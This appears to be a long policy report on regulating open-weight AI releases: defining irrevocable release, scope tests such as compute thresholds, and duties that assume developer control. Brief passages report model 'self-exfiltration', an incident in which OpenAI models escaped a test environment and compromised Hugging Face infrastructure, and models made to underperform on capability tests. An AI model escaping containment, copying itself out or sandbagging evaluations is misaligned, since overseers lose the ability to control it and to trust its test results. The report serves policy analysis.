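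Defining release by loss of control covers an encrypted model on a device that never connects to the internet. A handheld translator might run the same model for ten years, and its maker could not alter or end that use. Covering such devices makes sense for some duties but not for others. Testing the model before sale is worthwhile, because a fault such as dangerous advice would remain in every unit sold. But the owner cannot fine-tune the model or post it online, so there is less reason to test how strangers could modify it.

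Both answers depend on the encryption working. If one owner extracts the weights and uploads them, the maker has lost control of the model even if it can still update every phone. A company should not be able to avoid the duties by using protection that it expects attackers to break. The legal test would have to be whether the protection is likely to withstand the people who will try to defeat it.

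### A fine-tuning service

Some developers let customers train their own version of a hosted model on the developer's servers. The customer supplies the data and sends requests to the finished version, but never receives its weights. Customers might weaken safeguards this way, but the developer can inspect their data, log their requests and delete the version. The definition does not cover this service, and should cover it only if the customer can download the finished weights.

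A fine-tuning service may still deserve a different kind of scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act treats both a new fine-tuning capability and the release of weights as changes that may call for a new risk assessment. That is reasonable, but unlike released weights, a fine-tuning service can be withdrawn by the developer if the assessment proves wrong.

EU regulators already have to judge control in this setting. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the provider or the customer has modified a model through an API, but it gives no method for measuring control. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later document from the Commission's AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system.

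### Theft or leak

If someone steals the weights and posts them online, the developer loses control as completely as if it had published them. Under the definition, the developer has not released the model, because it did not make the model available. This is the right result for duties such as testing or giving notice before a release, since a developer whose weights are stolen never decides to release them. The upload is instead an irrevocable release by the thief, who could have kept that copy private.

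Existing texts treat theft as a security incident. Under SB 53, taking a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, which is better because a regulator that waits for an injury learns of the theft too late to warn anyone. The European Commission also includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

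Exposing weights through carelessness falls between theft and release. A developer that leaves weights on an unprotected server by mistake has broken a security duty. If it discovers the mistake and leaves the files there, it has made the model available, and the definition of release should apply from then on. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules on release by deliberately leaking its own model.

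### A small update to someone else's model

Someone who fine-tunes a public model can publish a file that contains only the changes to its weights, instead of a whole new model. The file does nothing by itself, so a court might decide that it is not a "model". Yet anyone with the original weights can combine the two, and the publisher cannot take the result back. Drafters can close this gap by defining "model" to include any file that others can readily combine with public material to produce a working model. Changes to a hosted model's weights would stay outside the definition, because outsiders do not have the original.

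It is less obvious that the publisher of an update should have any duties. The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that.

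The computation test therefore misses some of the changes that matter most for misuse. Without any threshold, however, the law would impose duties on many hobbyists, including people who have only taught a model a new writing style. The definition should cover all published updates, because their publishers cannot withdraw them. A separate test of danger can then determine which publishers have duties. Those duties should apply only to the change, as recital 109 of the AI Act provides for those who become providers by modifying a model.

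### A training recipe without weights

A developer could publish the code, data and settings needed to train a model but keep the weights private. The developer cannot recall this material, but the definition does not cover its publication because nobody else can use the model until someone has trained it. This exclusion is right for the largest models, because a reader would still need a data centre and a great deal of money to train one, and a duty on publishing such material would affect ordinary scientific papers.

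The answer becomes less certain as training gets cheaper. NTIA thinks it is quite possible that personal computers will someday train models comparable to the most advanced ones at the time of its report. If a recipe let anyone produce a dangerous model overnight on a laptop, publishing the recipe would have almost the same effect as publishing the weights. A definition that includes whatever others can "readily" turn into a working model could cover such a recipe without an amendment, but developers would need guidance on how much work must remain for what they publish to fall outside the definition.

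### The objection that the test only renames open weights

Almost every release that meets the definition today is a public download of weights, so a critic could call it a disguised rule on open-weight models. If legislators who want to regulate those models said so plainly, developers would know whether the law applied to them.

The definition also covers the offline translator and the files sold unconditionally to ten banks, although both could be closed commercial products. It would exclude downloadable weights that the developer could reliably switch off, if such weights could be made. A law that named open weights would get all three cases wrong.

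Some evidence suggests that functional wording lasts longer. Cavello and colleagues report that ChatGPT's release prompted a push to revise legal definitions that were based on what AI systems can do. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that covers automated decision systems whatever their technology, needed no such change. But Congress has not passed the bill, so no court has had to apply its definition to a difficult case.

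The critic is right that duties on irrevocable release would fall mainly on open-weight developers, however neutral the wording. Meyers and colleagues accept that law may favour one way of organising an industry if "higher-order goals like accountability" clearly justify it. Developers cannot correct a mistake after an irrevocable release, which is a good reason for stricter checks beforehand, but legislators should defend the unequal effect openly rather than rely on the neutral wording to excuse it.

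The critic's concern about certainty has a simpler remedy, which is to name the common case as an example. The U.S. Senate bill does this when it mentions open-source release. Examples in the statute are especially useful in the United States, where, as Cavello and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened the authority of agencies to interpret unclear laws. With the changes that the hard cases call for, the definition becomes:

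> A release is irrevocable if it makes a model available to persons outside the releaser's control in a way that leaves the releaser no effective means to prevent, alter or end its use without their cooperation. "Model" includes anything that others can readily turn into a working model using public material. Publishing usable weights for anyone to download is an irrevocable release.

A developer that posts its weights online would know at once that this definition applies. A company that sells encrypted devices or relies on contracts would have to show that its controls work before handing anything over.

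## Deciding which models the duties cover

Legislators need a scope test to decide which models the duties cover. Few people would want a law about a small model that sorts recipes, even though its developer cannot take it back after release either. Models that meet the test are called covered models. The test can depend on how much computation the training took, what the model can do, how large the developer is, or what the model is meant for.

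Meyers and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. An open-weight developer whose model enters that category loses the exemption and also takes on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

### Counting training operations

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and California's vetoed SB 1047 both used 10²⁶. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

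> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that weight.

| Model | Estimated operations | EU line of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Under |
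| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Over |
| Sparse model, 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Under |

A sparse model sends each token through only some of its weights, and only these active weights enter the formula. The result for the third model would be the same even if it had a trillion weights in total.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call training compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it tends to single out companies with large budgets. Outsiders can also check it in principle. Open weights help because anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but the number of training tokens still has to come from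 the developer. In practice, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that companies report, and none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to verify them.

The count of training compute is also uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count a training run twice if it fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning while people use it. A legislature could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to prefer answers that keep their models below the threshold.

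### Distillation and longer thinking

A compute threshold treats hosted and open-weight models alike, but it is not neutral between methods of building them. Meyers and colleagues doubt that it will keep tracking risk, because developers are finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. One way is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce them. Suppose the teacher is the 405-billion-parameter model in the table, and the student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Meyers and colleagues think the student is likely to inherit risks from the teacher, but the law presumes systemic risk only for the teacher.

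The student model could cross the threshold if the law also counts the teacher's computation, another question Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the teacher generates all 15 trillion tokens, it adds about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the student over the threshold. If it generates one trillion and the rest is ordinary text, it adds only 8.1 × 10²³.

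Meyers and colleagues explain that the European Commission's guidelines treat a distilled model as part of the original model when the original's provider does the distilling, but not when another company does. This gap matters more for open-weight models, because the publisher cannot detect or stop people who collect a downloaded model's answers to train another model.

Models can also become more capable after training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better with more computing time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it surveys counts computation during use. The developer of a hosted model decides how long it may work on a request,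 but people who download the weights can decide that for themselves. A well-funded user may therefore get better performance from a model than its developer saw.

### Moving the line

Although distillation lets some capable models escape the EU threshold, developers are using more computation for training, so more and more models that are no longer near the frontier exceed it. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's voluntary code of practice assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Their statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. According to *Hardware-Level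 Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If that continues, it will grow relative to a fixed threshold by a factor of 4 in one year and 64 in three.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt itself. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. But the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the July text still sets it at 10²⁵. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

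If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶, all three models in the table would fall below it. Erben and colleagues recommend using computation to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would suit a regulator with a small staff. This approach suits open-weight models less well, because a model can drop out of the top 20 and still be just as dangerous. Anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards, so publishing one can add considerable marginal risk even if closed models have had the same abilities for six months. This argument is much weaker once an equally capable open-weight model is already public.

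Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple, technology-neutral alternative that is harder to manipulate. The criteria for designating models by decision in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act already refer to registered business users and registered end-users. But people who download weights need not register with the developer, so a widely used open model might have no registered users. The developer also cannot know the number of users before release, when the duties would have to apply.

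The number of users is a better criterion for covering a model for some risks than for others. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* considers harms such as bias, which grow as more people use a model. But a model that could help someone build a weapon may cause serious harm even if only one person uses it.

### Measuring what a model can do

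Legislators can avoid proxies by basing the duties on capability itself. This is the most neutral approach because it treats models the same whether their abilities came from a huge training run, a teacher model or better data. Article 51 of the AI Act already allows this, since a model also has systemic risk if suitable benchmarks show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, although its training took only 10²⁴ operations.

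It is less clear what a provider would have to show or disprove. On its face, Article 51 of the EU AI Act makes high-impact capabilities enough to classify a model as one "with systemic risk". But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present "systemic risk" as the Act defines it in a separate article.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one weighted figure and compare it with a reference model's. It recommends updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Frequent updates keep the test current, but a developer may start training a model under one threshold and finish under another.

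Developers can try to avoid a capability test by making a model underperform, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose countermeasures. Open weights make this easier because a developer could leave out a skill that others can restore with a little fine-tuning. The model would then score below the threshold at release and above it a week later. The relevant capability is therefore what the model could do after others have modified it. A general score can also miss a specialised danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would not effectively assess biological abilities.

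The main difficulty is that developers have to test a model before they know whether the law applies to it. If the law requires testing only of covered models, nobody has to run the test that would show a model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a rule would give developers a perverse incentive not to look for dangerous properties, since a company that finds none can say it has no duties.

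### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid both problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company knows its own budget, and the test does not depend on how the company trains its models. Startups would be exempt, and regulators could concentrate on a few firms. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

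They also argue that many dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems, and a rule about models would address neither failure. Regulating the company also removes the need to define a "new" model, because the company could report regularly on everything it is building. It could report separately before any major decision that poses a substantial marginal risk, which could easily include publishing weights.

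The case is strong for dangers inside a large laboratory, but weaker for open-weight releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast banks with drug manufacturers, whose actions after shipment don't usually make a medicine riskier. A published model is more like the medicine in this respect, because the downloaded copies will behave exactly as before even if the developer later reorganises or dismisses its safety team.

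Suppose a firm with thirty employees distils a strong open model, adds training in virology and publishes the result. This would cost far less than $1 billion, so the law would not apply and a regulator would have no authority over the release, even though the model is dangerous. The regulator would still have full authority over a large company releasing a harmless translation model.

A foreign laboratory could also stay below the $1 billion limit. The sparse model in the table took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the final training run takes about 2.1 million chip-hours and costs roughly $4.2 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would add a great deal, but the total could be many times higher and still fall below the limit. A regulator would have trouble checking the accounts of a foreign company that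 has no reason to cooperate. This gap is serious because the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from China.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. A second set of rules might work if only a manageable number of firms could build them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would last. They consider restricting possession of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think large developers would need their own rules in such a world, despite the difficulty with small firms.

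A law can also combine company and model tests. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss another combination, in which training one model above a threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. Both versions spare small companies, so they would also miss the thirty-person firm.

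### Regulating by intended use

Under a use test, whether the duties cover a model depends on what it is used for, such as hiring staff or approving loans. The test is neutral between hosted and open-weight models, because a bank that uses AI to decide on loans has the same duties whether it rents the model or downloads it. The bank also controls its own system, so it can keep records and stop using a model that makes bad decisions.

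Tests based on how a model is used can still leave some cases unclear. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to things such as jobs and credit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

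A more basic problem for release duties is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, a gap in the AI Act's first draft that ChatGPT exposed. A developer could avoid a law based on intended use by stating no purpose or a harmless one, and downloaders could then use the model however they liked. Someone planning an attack will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users generally cannot detect dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training. Use rules can govern a bank that downloads a model, but not the developer's decision to publish it.

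### A two-step trigger

A two-step trigger combines the early warning of a compute threshold with the accuracy of a capability test. A broad, cheap screen decides who must test, and the test decides who has the remaining duties. For open weights, the rule might read:

Before releasing a model irrevocably, a developer must test it if its training took more than 10²⁴ operations or if the developer built it from a covered model or that model's outputs. The other release duties apply if the test finds a listed dangerous capability.

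The figure of 10²⁴ is only an example. Developers know how much computation they use and what they are building on, so they cannot avoid the duty to test by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities. A screen also does less harm than an ordinary threshold when it covers too many models. The publisher of a harmless 70-billion-parameter model would have to run a test, but would then be free of the other duties.

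The table compares the trigger with the single tests, assuming that all three models have a dangerous capability.

| Scope test | Large company's 405-billion-parameter model | Foreign laboratory's sparse model | Small firm's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless the teacher's work counts |
| Measured capability | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered, if someone tests it |
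| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Covered | Depends on its whole budget | Not covered |
| Intended use | Not covered at release | Not covered at release | Not covered at release |
| Two-step trigger | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the teacher was a covered model |

The AI Act takes a similar approach but puts the burden of proof on the provider. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission, and the model is presumed to be covered unless the provider proves otherwise. Meyers and colleagues point out that, under the Act, providers are expected to succeed only "exceptionally". The experts who drafted the safety chapter want a quick and reliable way to challenge the presumption. This would be even more necessary with a lower threshold, because most of the models above it would be harmless.

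Small developers could still object to the cost of testing. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a tiered procedure in which a model that does poorly on individual benchmarks need not be tested on the rest. This would keep costs down for weak general models, but a specialised biology model should still be given a biological test even if it is bad at mathematics.

The screen would miss models from a small firm that found a much more efficient training method or concealed its use of a teacher model. A regulator could have a reserve power to designate such models, as the Commission does, but if it first learns of an open-weight model on the day of publication, designation comes too late to require a test before release.

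## Duties that assume the developer still has control

Once a law covers a model, its developer has duties, and some of them require powers that end when the developer publishes the weights. A control-dependent duty is one that can be met only by someone who can still observe, alter or stop the model in use. Suppose a statute contains this sentence:

> A developer must stop any serious misuse of its model within 72 hours of learning about it.

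The duty applies to every developer, whatever technology it uses. The developer of a hosted model can comply by closing the user's account, but a developer that has published its weights has no account to close and may learn of the misuse from news reports.

### The argument in four steps

1. A technology-neutral duty applies to hosted and open-weight releases alike.
2. Some technology-neutral duties are control-dependent.
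3. After an irrevocable release, the releaser has no control over the copies that other people hold.
4. The releaser therefore cannot perform control-dependent duties for those copies.

The effect of a duty that nobody can perform depends on how authorities treat it. If they enforce it strictly, a developer can comply only by not publishing, so the duty is in effect a ban on open-weight releases. If they never enforce it, it changes nothing. If a court decides that legislators cannot have meant it for developers without control, those developers are exempt. The 72-hour sentence is compatible with all three outcomes, so a legislature that adopts it has not decided whether anyone may publish a covered model.

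The wording also leaves other outcomes open. A small fixed fine would act as a fee for noncompliance, which a rich developer could pay but a volunteer project could not. A regulator might also accept a substitute, such as a public warning.

The third step holds only for other people's copies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI openness into components, with model weights as one and "operational control and records" as another. A developer can publish the weights and still keep control and records for its own hosted version of the same model.

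### Reporting incidents

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the AI Act's four main duties for providers of models with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties depends on how the provider releases the model. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, legislators acknowledge that compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open-source release, and give this as a reason for early notification. A provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold.

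Developers can still evaluate a model after release because they keep their own copy. Incident reporting is harder because a developer has to find out about an incident first. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office, though LawAI questions how firmly the Act requires such reports. OpenAI could examine what the models had done because it was running them itself. If a stranger's downloaded copy had carried out the same attack, the model's developer might not have known about it, even though Hugging Face would have seen an intrusion.

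The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary text that providers can use to show compliance, starts its reporting deadlines when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The provider then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

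Suppose someone uses a modified open-weight model to break into a hospital's network in March, and the developer reads about it in July. The five-day reporting period starts in July. The developer can name the model and describe the harm, but the Code also calls for a root cause analysis that includes the inputs used, which are on the attacker's machine. The developer can still comply, because the Code requires information only to the best of the provider's knowledge and allows it to record what is missing. However, the report may add little to what the regulator could learn from the news.

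The Code is less clear about when the duty ends. A provider must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which includes adopting measures to mitigate the related systemic risks. If only disabling the copies would mitigate those risks, the developer could owe reports indefinitely. A sensible regulator would accept a warning and a safer version instead, but a developer cannot tell from the Code's definition of resolving an incident whether the regulator will.

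### Monitoring use

The Code also requires providers to monitor their models after placing them on the market. The methods it lists are only examples, so the duty does not require logs that an open-weight developer does not have. Such a developer can instead run a reporting channel or search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Other listed methods, such as analysing the metadata of requests, require control over the model. The Code lists one method, monitoring a model's hidden reasoning, expressly for models whose weights are not public.

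Publishing weights can help a developer comply. To support monitoring, providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists public download as one way to provide access. An open-weight developer may therefore already have met most of this requirement, without building the access programme that a hosted model needs.

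Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the provider stops making the model available on the market. This end point makes sense for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model could delete its official download page and arguably end its monitoring duty while thousands of copies keep running. A developer that found alarming misuse would then have a reason to withdraw the files and stop monitoring. It would be better for the duty to last until the model no longer adds appreciable risk, whether or not its developer still offers it.

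Most open-weight models in the EU are not subject to these duties. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duties after release, whether the models are hosted or open. They consider this a gap because serious incidents can also involve these models.

### Keeping risks acceptable

Under the Code, a provider may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it does not, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must first take measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". This requires more of an open-weight developer, who has to show beforehand that the risks will stay acceptable without later patches, even if people find better ways to modify the model two years later. The provider of a hosted model can promise to watch for new attacks and patch the model when they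 appear.

Nobody can predict that with confidence, so a strict regulator could use this clause to ban open-weight releases in effect. The Code's reading is more workable. It requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for people circumventing the safeguards. It also asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model. An open-weight developer therefore needs a wider margin but does not need to be certain.

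The Code lists some safeguards that can outlast publication, such as cleaning the training data, and some that cannot, such as filtering inputs and outputs. It also lists withholding the weights at first. Özcan and colleagues describe the general approach as steering open-weight developers towards pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring after release is so difficult.

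This adaptation shows that a largely neutral text can work for open models if someone supplies alternatives for each duty. But these alternatives come from a voluntary code. A provider that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act, and Article 55 alone gives little indication of what the Commission would accept for a model the provider can no longer change.

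### Withdrawal and recall

The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there to reduce a systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) includes model recalls among the enforcement actions that would become available on 2 August 2026.

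The Act does not define recall for a model. The definitions published by the European Commission cover recall only for AI systems, which are products that may be built around a model. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it, after deployers have received it. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

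If these meanings also apply to models, an open-weight developer can carry out part of a withdrawal by deleting its official files and asking hosts to remove copies. A recall is harder, and it may not even cover a copy on a hobbyist's laptop, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. For professional users, the word "aiming" can be read two ways. On a lenient reading, a notice asking everyone to delete their copies is a recall, even if nobody obeys it. On a strict reading, a measure with no prospect of success does not count, so a developer could never comply and would be foolish to publish a covered model if it expected this reading to apply.

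The power is much more useful before publication. If a provider opens a hosted service in the EU first, as Moonshot did in this report's example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Commission could in principle ask it to restrict supply by keeping the weights private. Moonshot waited only twelve days before publishing the weights, which leaves very little time to establish whether such a request is justified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs.

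### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from certain duties, but not from the ones they cannot perform. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model: keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

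This exemption probably exists because an open release already makes much of the information public. Lack of control cannot be the reason, since a developer can write documentation as easily after publication as before. The availability of information also explains why the other two duties remain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

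The Act excuses some open-weight developers from paperwork they could do, but because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk, it gives none of them express relief from later duties they may be unable to perform. Legislators had good reason not to extend the exemption, since a developer could then escape the duty to mitigate systemic risks by releasing a dangerous model to everyone. But the Act leaves the question of what compliance means for a published model to the Commission and the Code, which is the kind of delegation that Almada considers the essence of technology-neutral law.

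### California's shutdown clause

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." Open-source developers feared that this would include shutting down copies on other people's computers. No developer could guarantee that, so on this reading the clause would have banned open-weight releases of covered models without mentioning them.

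Legislators changed the definition so that, in the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer that had published its weights would still have had to be able to switch off its own service, but not other people's copies. This small change in wording replaced a possible ban with an exemption, although both versions were equally technology-neutral.

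The dispute continued after the amendment. The final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that their models and covered derivatives, including many versions made by other people, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mozilla, in joint comments with Hugging Face and the open-model research group EleutherAI, warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* predicted that the bill would discourage the sharing of models.

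These critics had a point, since a developer cannot supervise what modifiers do. But unlike a shutdown duty, a duty of reasonable care can be met before publication, by testing the model and, if necessary, keeping the weights private. The remaining disagreement was about how much risk a developer should be responsible for and how certain it could be about the extent of that responsibility. Newsom did not settle this in his veto message. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

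### Protecting weights from theft

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois act signed in July 2026 all require developers to guard model weights against theft. This duty is useful only while the weights are secret, because anyone can download them once the developer has published them. SB 53 accounts for this by limiting the duty to "unreleased" model weights.

EU law reaches the same result in more steps. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says that cybersecurity should take account of accidental leaks, "unauthorised releases" and theft, throughout the model's life "if appropriate". A release the developer chooses to make is not unauthorised. The Code states that providers will protect a model until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them.

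Ending the security duty at publication is sensible, but it creates an odd incentive. Protecting weights from capable thieves is expensive, and a developer can stop paying for that protection by publishing the weights. Under the Code, the developer must first judge that the risks of release are acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not itself forbid any release. If a company's own framework permits publication, the company can end its security duty for those weights by publishing them.

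The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights are publicly available. The reasoning is that theft adds little risk when the thief could download a better model for free. But after one reckless release, other providers may stop protecting all of their models that are less capable than the released one. A comparison of general capability would also miss a weaker model's specialised dangers.

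Even a developer that intends to publish its weights needs to keep them secure until then. If someone steals the weights during testing, the developer loses the chance to fix a fault or to decide against release. The developer may also have versions it never intends to publish, such as one trained without refusals for use in evaluations.

The state laws also require developers to report safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. These deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so an open-weight developer that never hears of an incident does not have to report it. California partly makes up for this by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public too. A hospital or security firm that investigates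 an attack can therefore report it without knowing who developed the model.

### What a developer can still do after release

The table sorts the main duties by whether a developer can perform them for copies that other people hold.

| Duty | Where it appears | After an irrevocable release |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation up to date | AI Act, Article 53 | Possible |
| Test the model again | AI Act, Article 55 | Possible, using the developer's own copy |
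| Report serious incidents | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Partly possible, because the developer depends on what others tell it |
| Monitor use | EU Code of Practice | Partly possible, through public sources and volunteers |
| Reduce newly discovered risks | AI Act, Article 55 | Partly possible, through warnings and new versions |
| Withdraw the model | AI Act, Article 93 | Partly possible, by removing official files |
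| Recall or shut down all copies | AI Act, Article 93, on a strict reading | Impossible |
| Keep the weights secret | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | Impossible |

Duties to produce information mostly survive publication, while duties to change what copies do mostly fail. The partly possible ones need the most careful drafting, because a developer can make an honest effort and still not achieve the result. Legislators can avoid leaving the outcome to chance by stating what happens when control is gone. The 72-hour duty from the start of this section could continue in any of these ways:

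> No one may irrevocably release a model unless they can still perform this duty afterwards.

> This duty applies only to copies that the developer controls.

> For copies it does not control, the developer must instead warn the public and any host it knows to be distributing them.

The first is an open ban, because nobody could meet its condition. The second is an exemption, and the third replaces the duty with one that a developer can perform. All three are as technology-neutral as the original sentence. A legislature might reasonably choose the ban for a model that could help kill thousands of people. It might choose the warning for a model that has become good at finding software flaws, since potential victims can still protect themselves.

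### Age signals and software stewards

California has had a similar problem with operating systems. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operating-system providers from 1 January 2027 to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adult, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a later amending bill.

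The drafters defined a provider by function, as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" on a general-purpose device. Tom's Hardware reported in *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* that this definition covered Linux, the open-source system that many companies and volunteer groups distribute in their own versions. Apple and Microsoft have user accounts and staff to build the age signal. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that a volunteer project may have no central accounts, and that the law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. According to the digital-rights group EFF, open-source developers regarded the law as an existential threat.

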